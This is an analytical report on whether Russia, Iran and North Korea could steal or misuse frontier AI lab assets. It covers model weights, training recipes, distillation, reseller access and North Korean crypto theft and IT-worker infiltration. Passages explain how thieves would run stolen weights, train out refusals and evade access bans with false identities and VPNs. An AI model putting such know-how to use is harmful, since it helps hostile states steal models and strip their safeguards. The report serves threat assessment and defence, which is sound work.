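# Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats to frontier AI labs: motives, capacity and comparison with China

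## The assets of an AI lab, the three states' agencies, and how a threat is assessed

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and find flaws in computer systems, and governments now treat them as a matter of national security as well as commerce. Russia, Iran and North Korea are all hostile to the United States, where most of these labs are based, and all three have spent years breaking into Western technology firms. They might also target frontier AI, but it is not obvious that they would, or that a theft by them would matter as much as one by China. China has AI companies that could immediately use a stolen model or training method. The other three have no AI industry on that scale, and much of their hacking is for purposes that have little to do with AI.

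Headlines about "hackers and AI" tend to conflate misuse of an AI product, intrusion into an AI company, and theft of a model. Asking a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email is misuse, and getting into an employee's mailbox at an AI company is intrusion. Only taking the model itself counts as stealing it. Phillips's *Google Warns Chinese and Russian Hackers Are Targeting US Defense Companies* describes a case, taken from Google, in which hackers linked to North Korea stole sensitive data from a California defence company involved in AI development. The case is easy to misclassify because it was a real intrusion and the victim worked on AI, but that victim was a defence company, not a frontier lab.

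### What a lab holds

The most obvious target is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) centred its study of AI security on weights because they condense everything expensive about a model (data, methods, months of computing) into something a thief can copy. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids these costs and pays only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights. The owner cannot then monitor how the stolen model is used or cut off access to it.

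The size of frontier weights helps defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than the theft of a document. Few employees need to read the whole file, so a lab can keep it behind an interface that runs the model but does not allow copying. But the lab cannot keep the model offline, because paying customers expect to use it at all hours. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two: Meta's in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Neither leak required a spy agency, since in both cases the company had given copies to outsiders and one of those copies leaked.

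Recipes are the methods and know-how for training a model. RAND calls them algorithmic insights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also counts techniques for improving a finished model and running it cheaply. Recipes range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. They are spread across code, design documents, chat channels and researchers' heads, so a lab cannot gather them onto one guarded server. Experts at the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design beneath today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. They also rated human spying and slips by staff as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states.

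A recipe is valuable because it saves computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. On that trend, a developer whose methods are two years old needs roughly eight times the computing power for the same result, so a good stolen recipe can replace many chips. Unlike weights, a recipe also carries over from one model to the next. But the thief still needs chips, data and engineers to train anything with it, and some recipes lose their advantage within weeks because others find the same trick or a better one.

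Access means the ability to use a model through its owner's service, with or without permission. It is by far the easiest asset on the list to get, since a false name and a payment card may be enough. The owner can also take it away more easily than any other asset, by monitoring what the user asks and closing the account.

Access does offer one indirect way to copy the model's abilities, called distillation. The copier asks the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. Labs do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor's model is a kind of theft, although no files are taken. The copy is usually partial, and the copier must already have a decent model and the chips to train it. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* reports Google's finding that such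 attempts are increasing, and American labs have accused Chinese companies of making them on a large scale.

Training data has limited value to a thief. RAND repeated a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes, but labs collect much of this material from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, and an attacker can do the same. Customers' conversations with a model are a more attractive target, since an intelligence service might want them for reasons unrelated to AI.

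The last asset is the computing sites, the data centres full of chips where labs train and run their models. An attacker can damage a data centre, halt it, or secretly use its chips, but can't copy it over a network. Both RAND studies, the most detailed public work on defending AI labs, focus on theft and largely leave out sabotage, so they offer little guidance on protecting these sites.

| Asset | Form | How widely it is spread | Likely route for an attacker | What the attacker still needs |
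|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Terabytes of numbers | A limited set of servers | Intrusion, an insider, a careless partner | Chips to run the model |
| Recipes | From a few sentences to a large body of code | Code, documents, chat, people's memories | Intrusion, recruitment, conversation | Chips, data and engineers to train a model |
| Access | An account | Every customer has some | False identity, stolen login, reseller | Very little, until the owner closes the account |
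| Data | Terabytes of text, plus customer records | Partly public already | Intrusion, or lawful collection | For training, the same as for recipes |
| Computing sites | Buildings, chips, power supply | A modest number of places | Cyberattack or physical attack | Nothing, if the aim is damage |

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, limit the value of any theft. A state that can download a good model for free gains from stealing a better one only the difference between the two, and only for as long as that difference lasts. RAND excluded open-weight models from its study, reasoning that guarding one copy is pointless when the rest of the world has the file.

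### What an attacker might want it for

A state might take an asset for its own use, either to run the model or to train a better one at home. It might also take an asset to sell, which includes ransoming it back to its owner. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without the means to exploit a recipe could still pass it to someone better equipped. Or a state might want to disrupt a lab by halting its work or damaging its data or buildings.

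What attackers need after an attack depends on their purpose. Those who want to use what they stole need the most, those who want to sell it need a buyer, and those who want to cause disruption may need nothing more. Theft can also be a means of disruption. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that tracks breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea, describes how North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures in 2014, stole confidential data and published it. The hackers had no use for the files beyond publishing them. A state could do the same with stolen weights. Without needing any chips, it could destroy much of the owner's commercial lead by posting them online.

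### Intent, capability and opportunity

The security firm CrowdStrike says defenders have to understand an adversary's identity, capabilities and intent. For AI labs, it helps to add opportunity and to assess each asset separately. Intent is whether the state wants the asset enough to spend effort and take risks to get it. Capability is whether its hackers and spies have the skill. Opportunity is whether there is a way in, which depends largely on the defender. The threat level is a judgement that combines all three, and it falls sharply if any one of them is very low. For example, a highly skilled hacking team poses little danger to an asset its government does not want. RAND's five attacker classes sort operations by skill and resources, so they measure only part of the threat.

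A state's capacity to use an asset, meaning its chips, data and engineers, affects the threat it poses by shaping its intent to steal. A government that cannot run a stolen model has less reason to steal one for its own use, although it may still hope to sell it.

The threat a state poses can depend on the asset, as North Korea's remote IT workers illustrate. Sekoia and Kudelski Security's *Beyond Lazarus*, a study from September 2026, puts their number in the thousands. They work for foreign companies under false identities, send their wages home and use their positions to support further operations. If a lab hired one as a contractor, that person might see internal chat and parts of the code, could copy out a useful method in an afternoon, and might have a government that knew a buyer, so the threat to the lab's recipes would be serious. The threat to its weights would be low, because the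 same contractor would probably have no permission to read them, would have to move terabytes past the lab's monitoring, and would be delivering them to a country that had to find the chips to run them.

### The agencies behind the hacking

Russia has three main hacking services. The SVR, its foreign intelligence service, specialises in quiet, long-running espionage. According to Microsoft, the American and British governments attribute the hacking group Midnight Blizzard to the SVR. The GRU, the military intelligence service, combines spying with sabotage. Its official name is now the Main Directorate of the General Staff, but people still use the old initials. The FSB, the domestic security service and main successor to the Soviet KGB, also hacks abroad.

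In Iran the work falls mainly to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, a civilian agency. According to The National (2025), the US Justice Department alleges that the Guard Corps employed three men tied to Mint Sandstorm, a group whose targets included officials and journalists. Iran denied involvement. In 2022 the US government identified another group, MuddyWater, as part of the ministry.

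North Korea's main hacking body has long been the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), though sources now use more than one name for it. *The Reconnaissance General Bureau* (Collins, 2026) traces it to a 2009 merger of an army reconnaissance unit with two intelligence offices of the ruling party, and places it directly under Kim Jong Un. In September 2025 a senior North Korean official mentioned a "General Reconnaissance Information Bureau" for the first time. South Korea's government presumes that this is an enlarged RGB, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea presumed to expand spy agency by bolstering intelligence capability* (2025). Daily NK, a news outlet with sources inside the country, puts the words of the new name in a different order and describes an agency that combines satellite, cyber, signals and human intelligence. Sekoia and Kudelski Security use GRIB, while Collins still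 uses RGB. All of these names refer to the same organisation or its direct successor.

The second North Korean body, the Ministry of State Security, is now called the National Intelligence Agency. North Korea Leadership Watch's *Internal Security and IC Changes* says the new name could be cosmetic but more likely reflects a secret police force turning towards foreign intelligence. If so, North Korea is gaining a second service with reason to seek secrets abroad. The MSMT also finds IT workers under many other institutions, including the defence ministry and the department that oversees the missile programme.

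### Why one group has several names

Hackers don't identify themselves, so a security firm works from traces such as a piece of malicious code, a rented server or a pattern of victims. It groups similar incidents into a cluster and names it, often long before anyone can tie it to a government office. Another firm, with different customers, sees different traces of the same hackers and groups the incidents differently. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* gives the example of a single group that goes by Midnight Blizzard, Cozy Bear, APT29 and UNC2452. UNC2452 began as a provisional label, with "UNC" standing for "uncategorized".

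Commerce is also part of the reason the names differ. CyberScoop observes that security firms like to brand the groups they track with their own names. In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike agreed to match up their lists, and they had reconciled more than 80 groups by the time they announced it. In July 2026 Google introduced another set of names, in which the second word marks the country: RELIC for Russia, ION for Iran, NEPTUNE for North Korea. Exact matches between firms are rarely possible because no two of them see the same activity, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026). The table gives the most common names, and the matches are approximate.

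| Agency | Group | Other names | Google's name since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: SVR | Midnight Blizzard | APT29, Cozy Bear | ICE RELIC |
| Russia: GRU | Forest Blizzard | APT28, Fancy Bear | LAKE RELIC |
| Russia: GRU | Sandworm | APT44 | SANDWORM RELIC |
| Russia: FSB | Turla | Secret Blizzard | TURLA RELIC |
| Iran: Revolutionary Guard | Mint Sandstorm | Charming Kitten; overlaps with APT35 and APT42 | RICH ION, CALANQUE ION |
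| Iran: intelligence ministry | MuddyWater | Mango Sandstorm, Static Kitten | MUDDY ION |
| North Korea: RGB or successor | TraderTraitor | Jade Sleet, UNC4899 | Not in Google's published selection |
| North Korea: RGB or successor | Andariel | Onyx Sleet, APT45 | GRASS NEPTUNE |
| North Korea: National Intelligence Agency | ScarCruft | APT37 | PLAIN NEPTUNE |

Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* argues that such names hide who is responsible and give dangerous people some glamour, and that a cross-reference list will not fix this. This criticism is fair where a government has already named the agency. But often nobody outside the agency knows it is responsible, and a neutral label at least lets a firm publish what it saw.

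The name "Lazarus Group" needs the most care, because journalists and officials have applied it to almost any North Korean hacker. The MSMT restricts it to four groups under one RGB institute, while Sekoia and Kudelski Security divide what used to be called Lazarus into six groups. They add that Pyongyang keeps reorganising these units, partly to stop any one of them from growing too powerful, and that this makes attribution harder for foreign governments. The number of North Korean groups may therefore rise from one report to the next because the hackers were classified differently, even if there are no more of them.

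## What stolen weights, recipes or access would be worth to each state

To use stolen weights, a thief needs chips with enough memory to hold the whole model at once, and engineers to write or adapt software that spreads the model over those chips, passes requests in and sends answers back. If the lab trained the model to refuse requests about hacking or weapons, the engineers will probably want to train those refusals out, which takes skill but far less computing than building a model. This is ordinary engineering, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat stolen weights as something an adversary can use straight away. They consider a recipe worth much less to a thief who can't train a model with it.

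### Sixteen chips to run a model, thousands to train one

Labs rarely publish the size of their models, so this example assumes a stolen model with 2 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in its weights), each taking up one byte. The file would then be 2,000 gigabytes. AI chips usually come in servers of eight, and Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory per chip, so two servers have 2,256 gigabytes. That is just enough to run the model, with 256 gigabytes left for the working memory that each conversation uses. Two servers would be enough for a hacking unit or a team of weapons engineers, but far too few for a national chatbot with millions of users.

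Engineers can shrink the file by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this usually makes the model somewhat worse. The table applies the same arithmetic to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. The chip counts cover only the parameters, not working memory.

| Model | Storage per parameter | Size | Chips needed (141 GB each) | Eight-chip servers |
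|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed stolen model, 2 trillion parameters | One byte | 2,000 GB | 15 | 2 |
| Assumed stolen model, 2 trillion parameters | Half a byte | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | One byte | 2,800 GB | 20 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | Half a byte | 1,400 GB | 10 | 2 |

Sixteen chips is a tiny number by the industry's standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's in-house AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Export controls are unlikely to stop a determined government from getting two servers, which would fit in a van. The Kyiv School of Economics, or KSE (2026), says that smuggling for Russia's war effort needs a network of suppliers and distributors, and countries that don't observe the controls, because the war consumes so much. A government that only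 wants to run one stolen model doesn't need supplies on that scale.

Training a model is a different matter. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text, counting only the parameters that the model switches on for that token. Assume 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

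If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, sixteen chips would need about 89 years to complete the training run. Finishing in 90 days would take about 5,800 chips, assuming the first run succeeds. These assumptions are modest, and training a current frontier model probably takes a good deal more computation.

A single training run is also a small part of the total cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A thief with DeepSeek's recipe could have skipped many of the failed experiments, but would still have needed a large cluster of chips and people who could keep it running.

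### What a recipe is worth without the chips

Stolen recipes could help a country under sanctions, since better recipes reduce the computing power needed roughly threefold each year, but they wouldn't be enough to keep up with the leading labs, which are also adding chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. A state that stole every new recipe on the day it was written but never added a chip would keep up with the threefold gain, but its disadvantage in computing power would still grow about fivefold every year.

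A state in that position could still sell the recipe, which matters most for North Korea, or use it to close one particular gap. For instance, a better way of storing each parameter in half a byte would let it run the 2-trillion-parameter model on one server without the usual loss of quality. It could also apply stolen techniques for improving a finished model to an open-weight model, skipping the most expensive stage of training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider many of these techniques cheap enough for small teams.

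*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that Moonshot made its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by training Kimi K3 further. The model is a good example of how much a developer can improve a finished model, but Maier reports that Moonshot used substantially more computing power for this stage than it had before. Someone who stole Moonshot's method would still need the chips to use it.

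### What each state has at home

All three states have a very small share of the world's AI hardware. According to a summary of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world, including Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states. Training is even more concentrated. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

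Russia is the best equipped of the three states to use stolen AI technology. Its largest bank, Sber, and its main search company, Yandex, both train their own language models, so it has experienced engineers and companies that could use a stolen method. But it lacks advanced hardware. Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report from November, describes supercomputers running on ageing graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip), no advanced chipmaking at home, and no access to Nvidia's best products. Vladimir Putin said at an AI conference in Moscow that a shortage of electricity was one of the obstacles.

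In September 2026 German Gref, the head of Sber, said that developing AI in Russia was very hard under current conditions, and Yandex's director of AI development agreed, according to BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to both companies a month later.

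Russian firms have relied on "parallel import", bringing in goods without the maker's permission, but CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that GPU server deliveries by this route have dropped sharply. The Russian government has spent years trying to rid state systems and critical infrastructure of foreign technology. But a government working group has proposed letting them use foreign GPUs because there are no Russian ones, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026).

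China might fill the gap. Ahmed (2026) argues in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* that American export controls are creating the conditions for a chip trade between China and Russia. KSE finds that China is by far the most important country in getting controlled goods into Russia. But it also finds that the controls have considerably reduced Russia's imports of critical technology, so the Chinese route hasn't made up for what Russia lost.

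A Russian intelligence service could probably find the two servers needed to run stolen weights, since even a small national AI industry has thousands of chips. A stolen recipe would have some value to Sber or Yandex because it would help them get more out of hardware they struggle to replace. Russian models would improve but would still trail American and Chinese ones.

Iran has good engineering universities but loses many of their graduates to emigration, and US sanctions bar it from buying the same chips. It has no AI developer comparable to Sber or Yandex. Few organizations in Iran could use a training recipe, and stolen weights would be useful mainly to a small government team with smuggled or rented hardware. Iran could still use a method for adapting existing models, since its engineers can download open-weight models.

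North Korea's most visible technical talent works in hacking and fraudulent remote jobs, and the clearest recent evidence of what those people do with AI comes from one espionage group, Kimsuky. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians published an analysis of servers used by the group, which it places under the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The US Treasury sanctioned Kimsuky in 2023, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026). Kimsuky's hackers used the servers both to control infected computers and to develop tools, and the logs recorded what they installed.

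Genians found three free programs for running language models locally: Ollama, GPT4All and Msty. Someone had launched Ollama, because the pair of key files it creates when it first starts were present. GPT4All had a database that it creates when a user connects it to a folder of documents. The model can then search those documents and answer questions about them, which would help a spy agency that has stolen more files than its analysts can read. The hackers had also collected speech-recognition software, components for building AI agents, and add-ons that let models run on Nvidia graphics cards.

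This shows an interest in running models privately, but at a fairly elementary level. The folders held saved pages from Korean blogs, with titles describing them as complete guides to getting started. Genians found no training datasets or newly trained models, and concluded that the group was learning to build existing AI into its attacks. The programs are popular with hobbyists and run small models on an ordinary PC. Splitting a 2-trillion-parameter model across two servers is harder, but a competent team could learn to do it in weeks or months. The logs also come from a single group, and North Korea may well have better engineers elsewhere.

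Stolen weights would be of some practical use to North Korea if it could place sixteen suitable chips at home or in a friendly country. A full training recipe would be of almost no use to it, except to sell.

### The free alternative

The main argument against theft by any of these states is that they can already download open-weight models that are nearly as good. These cost nothing, come with instructions, and put no hacker or spy at risk. As the table above shows, a state with enough hardware to hold a stolen model of 2 trillion parameters can also hold Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter, so hardware limits give it no reason to prefer theft.

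How well open-weight models substitute for stolen weights depends on how far they trail closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. Earlier in the year the average was about four months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

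The gap is wider for hacking, which is what these states' cyber units would most likely want a model for. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The best closed models reached that level six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on slightly older models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

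Some of the general figures may understate how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, probably because developers of open-weight models tune them, deliberately or not, to the public tests. Attacking a real network is more like a secret test.

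Even so, free models can already build working attacks. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to build attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that free models were so close to the frontier that there was little point in debating restrictions on Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

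Uren's conclusion goes too far when six months of advantage matters, as it sometimes does. A model that finds software flaws the free models miss would give its user a stock of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed. An attacker can use many of those long after the free models have caught up. The advantage is smaller if defenders are using the same closed model to fix those flaws first. It's smaller still for a group like Kimsuky. The campaign that Genians analysed relied on emails with malicious shortcut files inside zip archives, a method the group has used for years. The best model of the last quarter would add little to it.

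Getting a better model early usually matters less for weapons work. A nuclear or missile programme that runs for decades gains little from having a better assistant six months sooner. The exception would be a step that the state's own scientists had been unable to solve. A stronger model could help them solve it, and the state would keep the answer for good.

The substitute argument is weakest for models that nobody outside the lab can use. All of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed models already on sale, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which a thief inside the lab could take. If a lab held a finished model for three months before release, a thief who stole it on the first day would be about six months ahead of open-weight models in general ability, by Raschka's figure, and nine or ten months ahead in hacking,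 by Lee and Barry's. The lead could be longer if the lab never released the model.

The thief can't use all of that time, because copying terabytes unnoticed could take weeks, and so could getting unfamiliar software to run on whatever chips are available. If these steps take two months, a ten-month lead shrinks to eight, but a three-month lead shrinks to one, which is hardly worth a major intelligence operation. The case for stealing weights is strongest for unreleased models with unusual hacking ability, and fairly weak for models a lab already sells.

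Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working exploits and deliberately weakened that ability before publishing the weights, according to Maier. If other developers do the same, free models could fall further behind in hacking while keeping pace in everything else, which would make theft more attractive. But another developer's model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. For now, a state that wants a capable model without safeguards does not need to steal one.

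### Why access may be worth more than weights

An account with a frontier lab gives the user a better model than any free one, and the user needs no chips because every request runs on the lab's hardware. States short of accelerators can therefore use American computing power for the price of a subscription. The lab's engineers also keep the service running and replace the model every few months, whereas a stolen copy becomes outdated.

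Stolen weights still have an advantage over a hosted model, because the lab can't see the questions, refuse them or cut off access. This matters most for secret work, since an intelligence service would be foolish to paste a list of its agents or a warhead design into an American company's website. Most of what hackers need is less sensitive. The person using Kimsuky's servers had three programs for running models locally but still used ChatGPT for everyday help. Genians found that this person typed a question in Korean about switching off a reporting feature in Microsoft's antivirus software, ran it through Google Translate and entered it into ChatGPT. This is only one operator, so it is weak evidence of how others work.

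The large American labs don't offer their services in Russia, Iran or North Korea. This is an obstacle for ordinary businesses, but they can pay to get around it. CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026) reports that large numbers of Russian companies now use "grey" resellers of foreign AI, a market that barely existed at the end of 2025. It puts spending at 100–150 million a month. If that means roubles, it is less than $2 million a month at the late-September exchange rate, a small sum for an economy the size of Russia's.

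State hackers find the bans even easier to evade, because they already use false identities and disguised connections in their work. The Kimsuky logs, for example, show a commercial VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. A ban still gives the lab grounds to close an account once it identifies the user, and it makes heavy, steady use risky. Someone who needs a few answers a day can open another account, but a ministry running its paperwork through Claude, or a company asking millions of questions to copy a model by distillation, would be much easier to spot.

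Bans on access to frontier AI services seem to be pushing users towards Chinese models, although in principle they also give the excluded states more reason to steal a model. Russian businesses are rapidly taking up Chinese models, which are cheaper and can run on Russian hardware, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). This alternative depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best weights. If they stopped, by choice or on Beijing's orders, Russia, Iran and North Korea would be left with ageing free models and whatever access they could get under false names, and a stolen model would be worth considerably more to them.

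## North Korea: hacking for revenue and whether AI assets could be sold

North Korea could do little with a stolen training recipe at home, so money would be its main reason to steal from a frontier lab. Its hackers already have a simpler way to make money: stealing cryptocurrency. US intelligence agencies estimate that North Korea probably stole $2 billion this way in 2025, and they believe the money helps fund the regime and its strategic weapons (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

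The MSMT, the group of governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, counts only thefts it can attribute with high certainty. It found that at least $1.65 billion was stolen in the first nine months of 2025 and $1.19 billion in 2024. The 2024 thefts made up about a third of the country's foreign-currency income, which would put that income at around $3.6 billion.

### How a cryptocurrency theft works

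A cryptocurrency exchange holds coins for its customers, and anyone with the right cryptographic keys can send those coins elsewhere within minutes. Hackers therefore look for employees or suppliers whose computers could give them access to the keys. According to the MSMT, one North Korean group posed as recruiters during 2024, contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies and sent them programming tests with malware hidden in the code.

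In a newer scheme, which the FBI calls FaceStealer, the hackers use a stolen account to invite someone the owner knows to a video meeting. During the meeting, they play webcam recordings of earlier victims, pretend there is a problem with the sound, and offer a "fix" that installs malware. They also record the new victim to use in the next meeting. The scheme brought in more than $400 million in 18 months (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*).

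The theft from Bybit, a large exchange based in Dubai, shows how hackers turn such a foothold into money. TraderTraitor, North Korea's most successful team of cryptocurrency thieves, carried it out. In early February 2025, probably using another fake job test, the team compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. From there the hackers got into Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account and altered the web page that Bybit's staff used. On 21 February the staff approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but actually gave the hackers control of a wallet that Bybit normally kept offline. The hackers took between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion, the range of figures the MSMT gives.

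On or about 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Korea Times' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) describes it as the biggest crypto theft in history. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor within days. According to Constantin's *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026), investigators believe the hackers got in through a software engineer's laptop. Binance later found other points of entry. An analyst quoted by Constantin said North Korea had taken roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years.

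The thieves then have to launder the coins, in a process that the MSMT describes as having up to nine steps. They swap the stolen coins for major cryptocurrencies such as Ether or Bitcoin. They use mixers, which pool many people's coins to make ownership hard to trace, and bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another. Near the end they convert the money into USDT, a "stablecoin" designed to stay worth one dollar, and send it to a broker, usually in China. The broker keeps a cut and pays out ordinary currency, often into Chinese bank accounts that North Koreans control.

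Much of the laundering after the Binance theft was automated. The tracing firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). A researcher at the security firm DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor usually passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers almost at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes the money.

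Thieves need someone to exchange stolen cryptocurrency, but that broker doesn't have to want a particular coin or check that it works. 38 North's *A Focus On “Cashing Out”* (2026) notes that brokers buy North Korea's coins at a discount. Thieves can also wait to sell coins, whereas a five-year-old AI model would be almost worthless. 38 North cites a 2022 estimate that North Korea was holding $170 million in unlaundered coins, some of them stolen in 2017.

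But laundering takes skill. In March 2024, a North Korean developer working for the online game Munchables stole $62.5 million from it. The thieves then found that services for quickly moving coins off the game's blockchain would transfer only about three Ether at a time, while the official route took 14 days. They returned nearly all of the money the next day.

### How much the victims got back

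Bybit recovered very little. Two months after the theft, its chief executive said 68.6% of the money was still traceable, 27.6% had "gone dark" and 3.8% was frozen, according to ForkLog. The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* gives a higher figure for the missing money, $868 million, presumably from a later date. According to one passage from the MSMT, North Korea had cashed out everything by September 2025, though according to another this was only likely. "Everything" can't be quite right unless someone released the frozen 3.8%, about $54 million.

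Binance did much better because the authorities moved faster. The US Secret Service says it began identifying and freezing coins within minutes, probably before TraderTraitor could pass them on. By 12 November several platforms had frozen $2.7 billion, and American court orders covered $1.2 billion of that. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), dated 23 November, gives a total of more than $2.9 billion frozen, seized or returned, and announces a court action to forfeit over $1.1 billion. That total is about 46% of the loss and an upper limit on what Binance has recovered, since frozen money may take a long time to return. The thieves and their launderers still had roughly $3.4 billion, more than twice the amount stolen from Bybit.

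Most of the proceeds become ordinary currency, but North Korea also trades directly in USDT. The MSMT reports that in 2025 a procurement agent planned to buy an armoured vehicle with nearly $1 million in USDT. Officials from the main arms-dealing agency had a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million. Using USDT is safer than carrying cash across borders, although its issuer can freeze it.

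### Remote workers

North Korea's second source of income is the wages of its remote IT workers. The MSMT estimates they earned $350–800 million in 2024. Each worker has a quota of at least $10,000 a month and may keep as little as 5–10% of what they earn. Most live in China, in teams under a manager.

The worker needs someone in the employer's country to receive the company laptop. Fortune (2025) describes Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who kept 90 such laptops at home and installed software that let North Koreans control them from abroad. Her operation helped fill 309 jobs at employers including Nike. The jobs paid $17.1 million in total, or about $55,000 each. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

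These workers do the jobs they were hired for, so they get the access those jobs require. BISI's *North Korea Uses AI-Generated Workers to Infiltrate European Firms* lists access to passwords, internal documents, source code, cloud systems and chat. It also cites a US case in which the scheme gave North Korea access to export-controlled technical data at a defence contractor. Such workers at cryptocurrency companies have used what they learned to help carry out large thefts, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2026, an FBI official said the bureau had found a North Korean doing contract work inside a federal agency, according to Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*.

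There is less evidence about AI companies. The MSMT lists AI among the sectors that the workers targeted in Europe in 2024, and one project in Britain was an AI web application, which is ordinary software work and very different from training frontier models. Among the frontier labs, Google has said that North Koreans applied for its jobs, according to Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025). Many of Google's jobs have nothing to do with AI, and applying doesn't mean they were hired. Still, nine security officials told Axios that every Fortune 500 company they had encountered had hired one of these workers by mistake. AI companies are probably not much better at spotting them.

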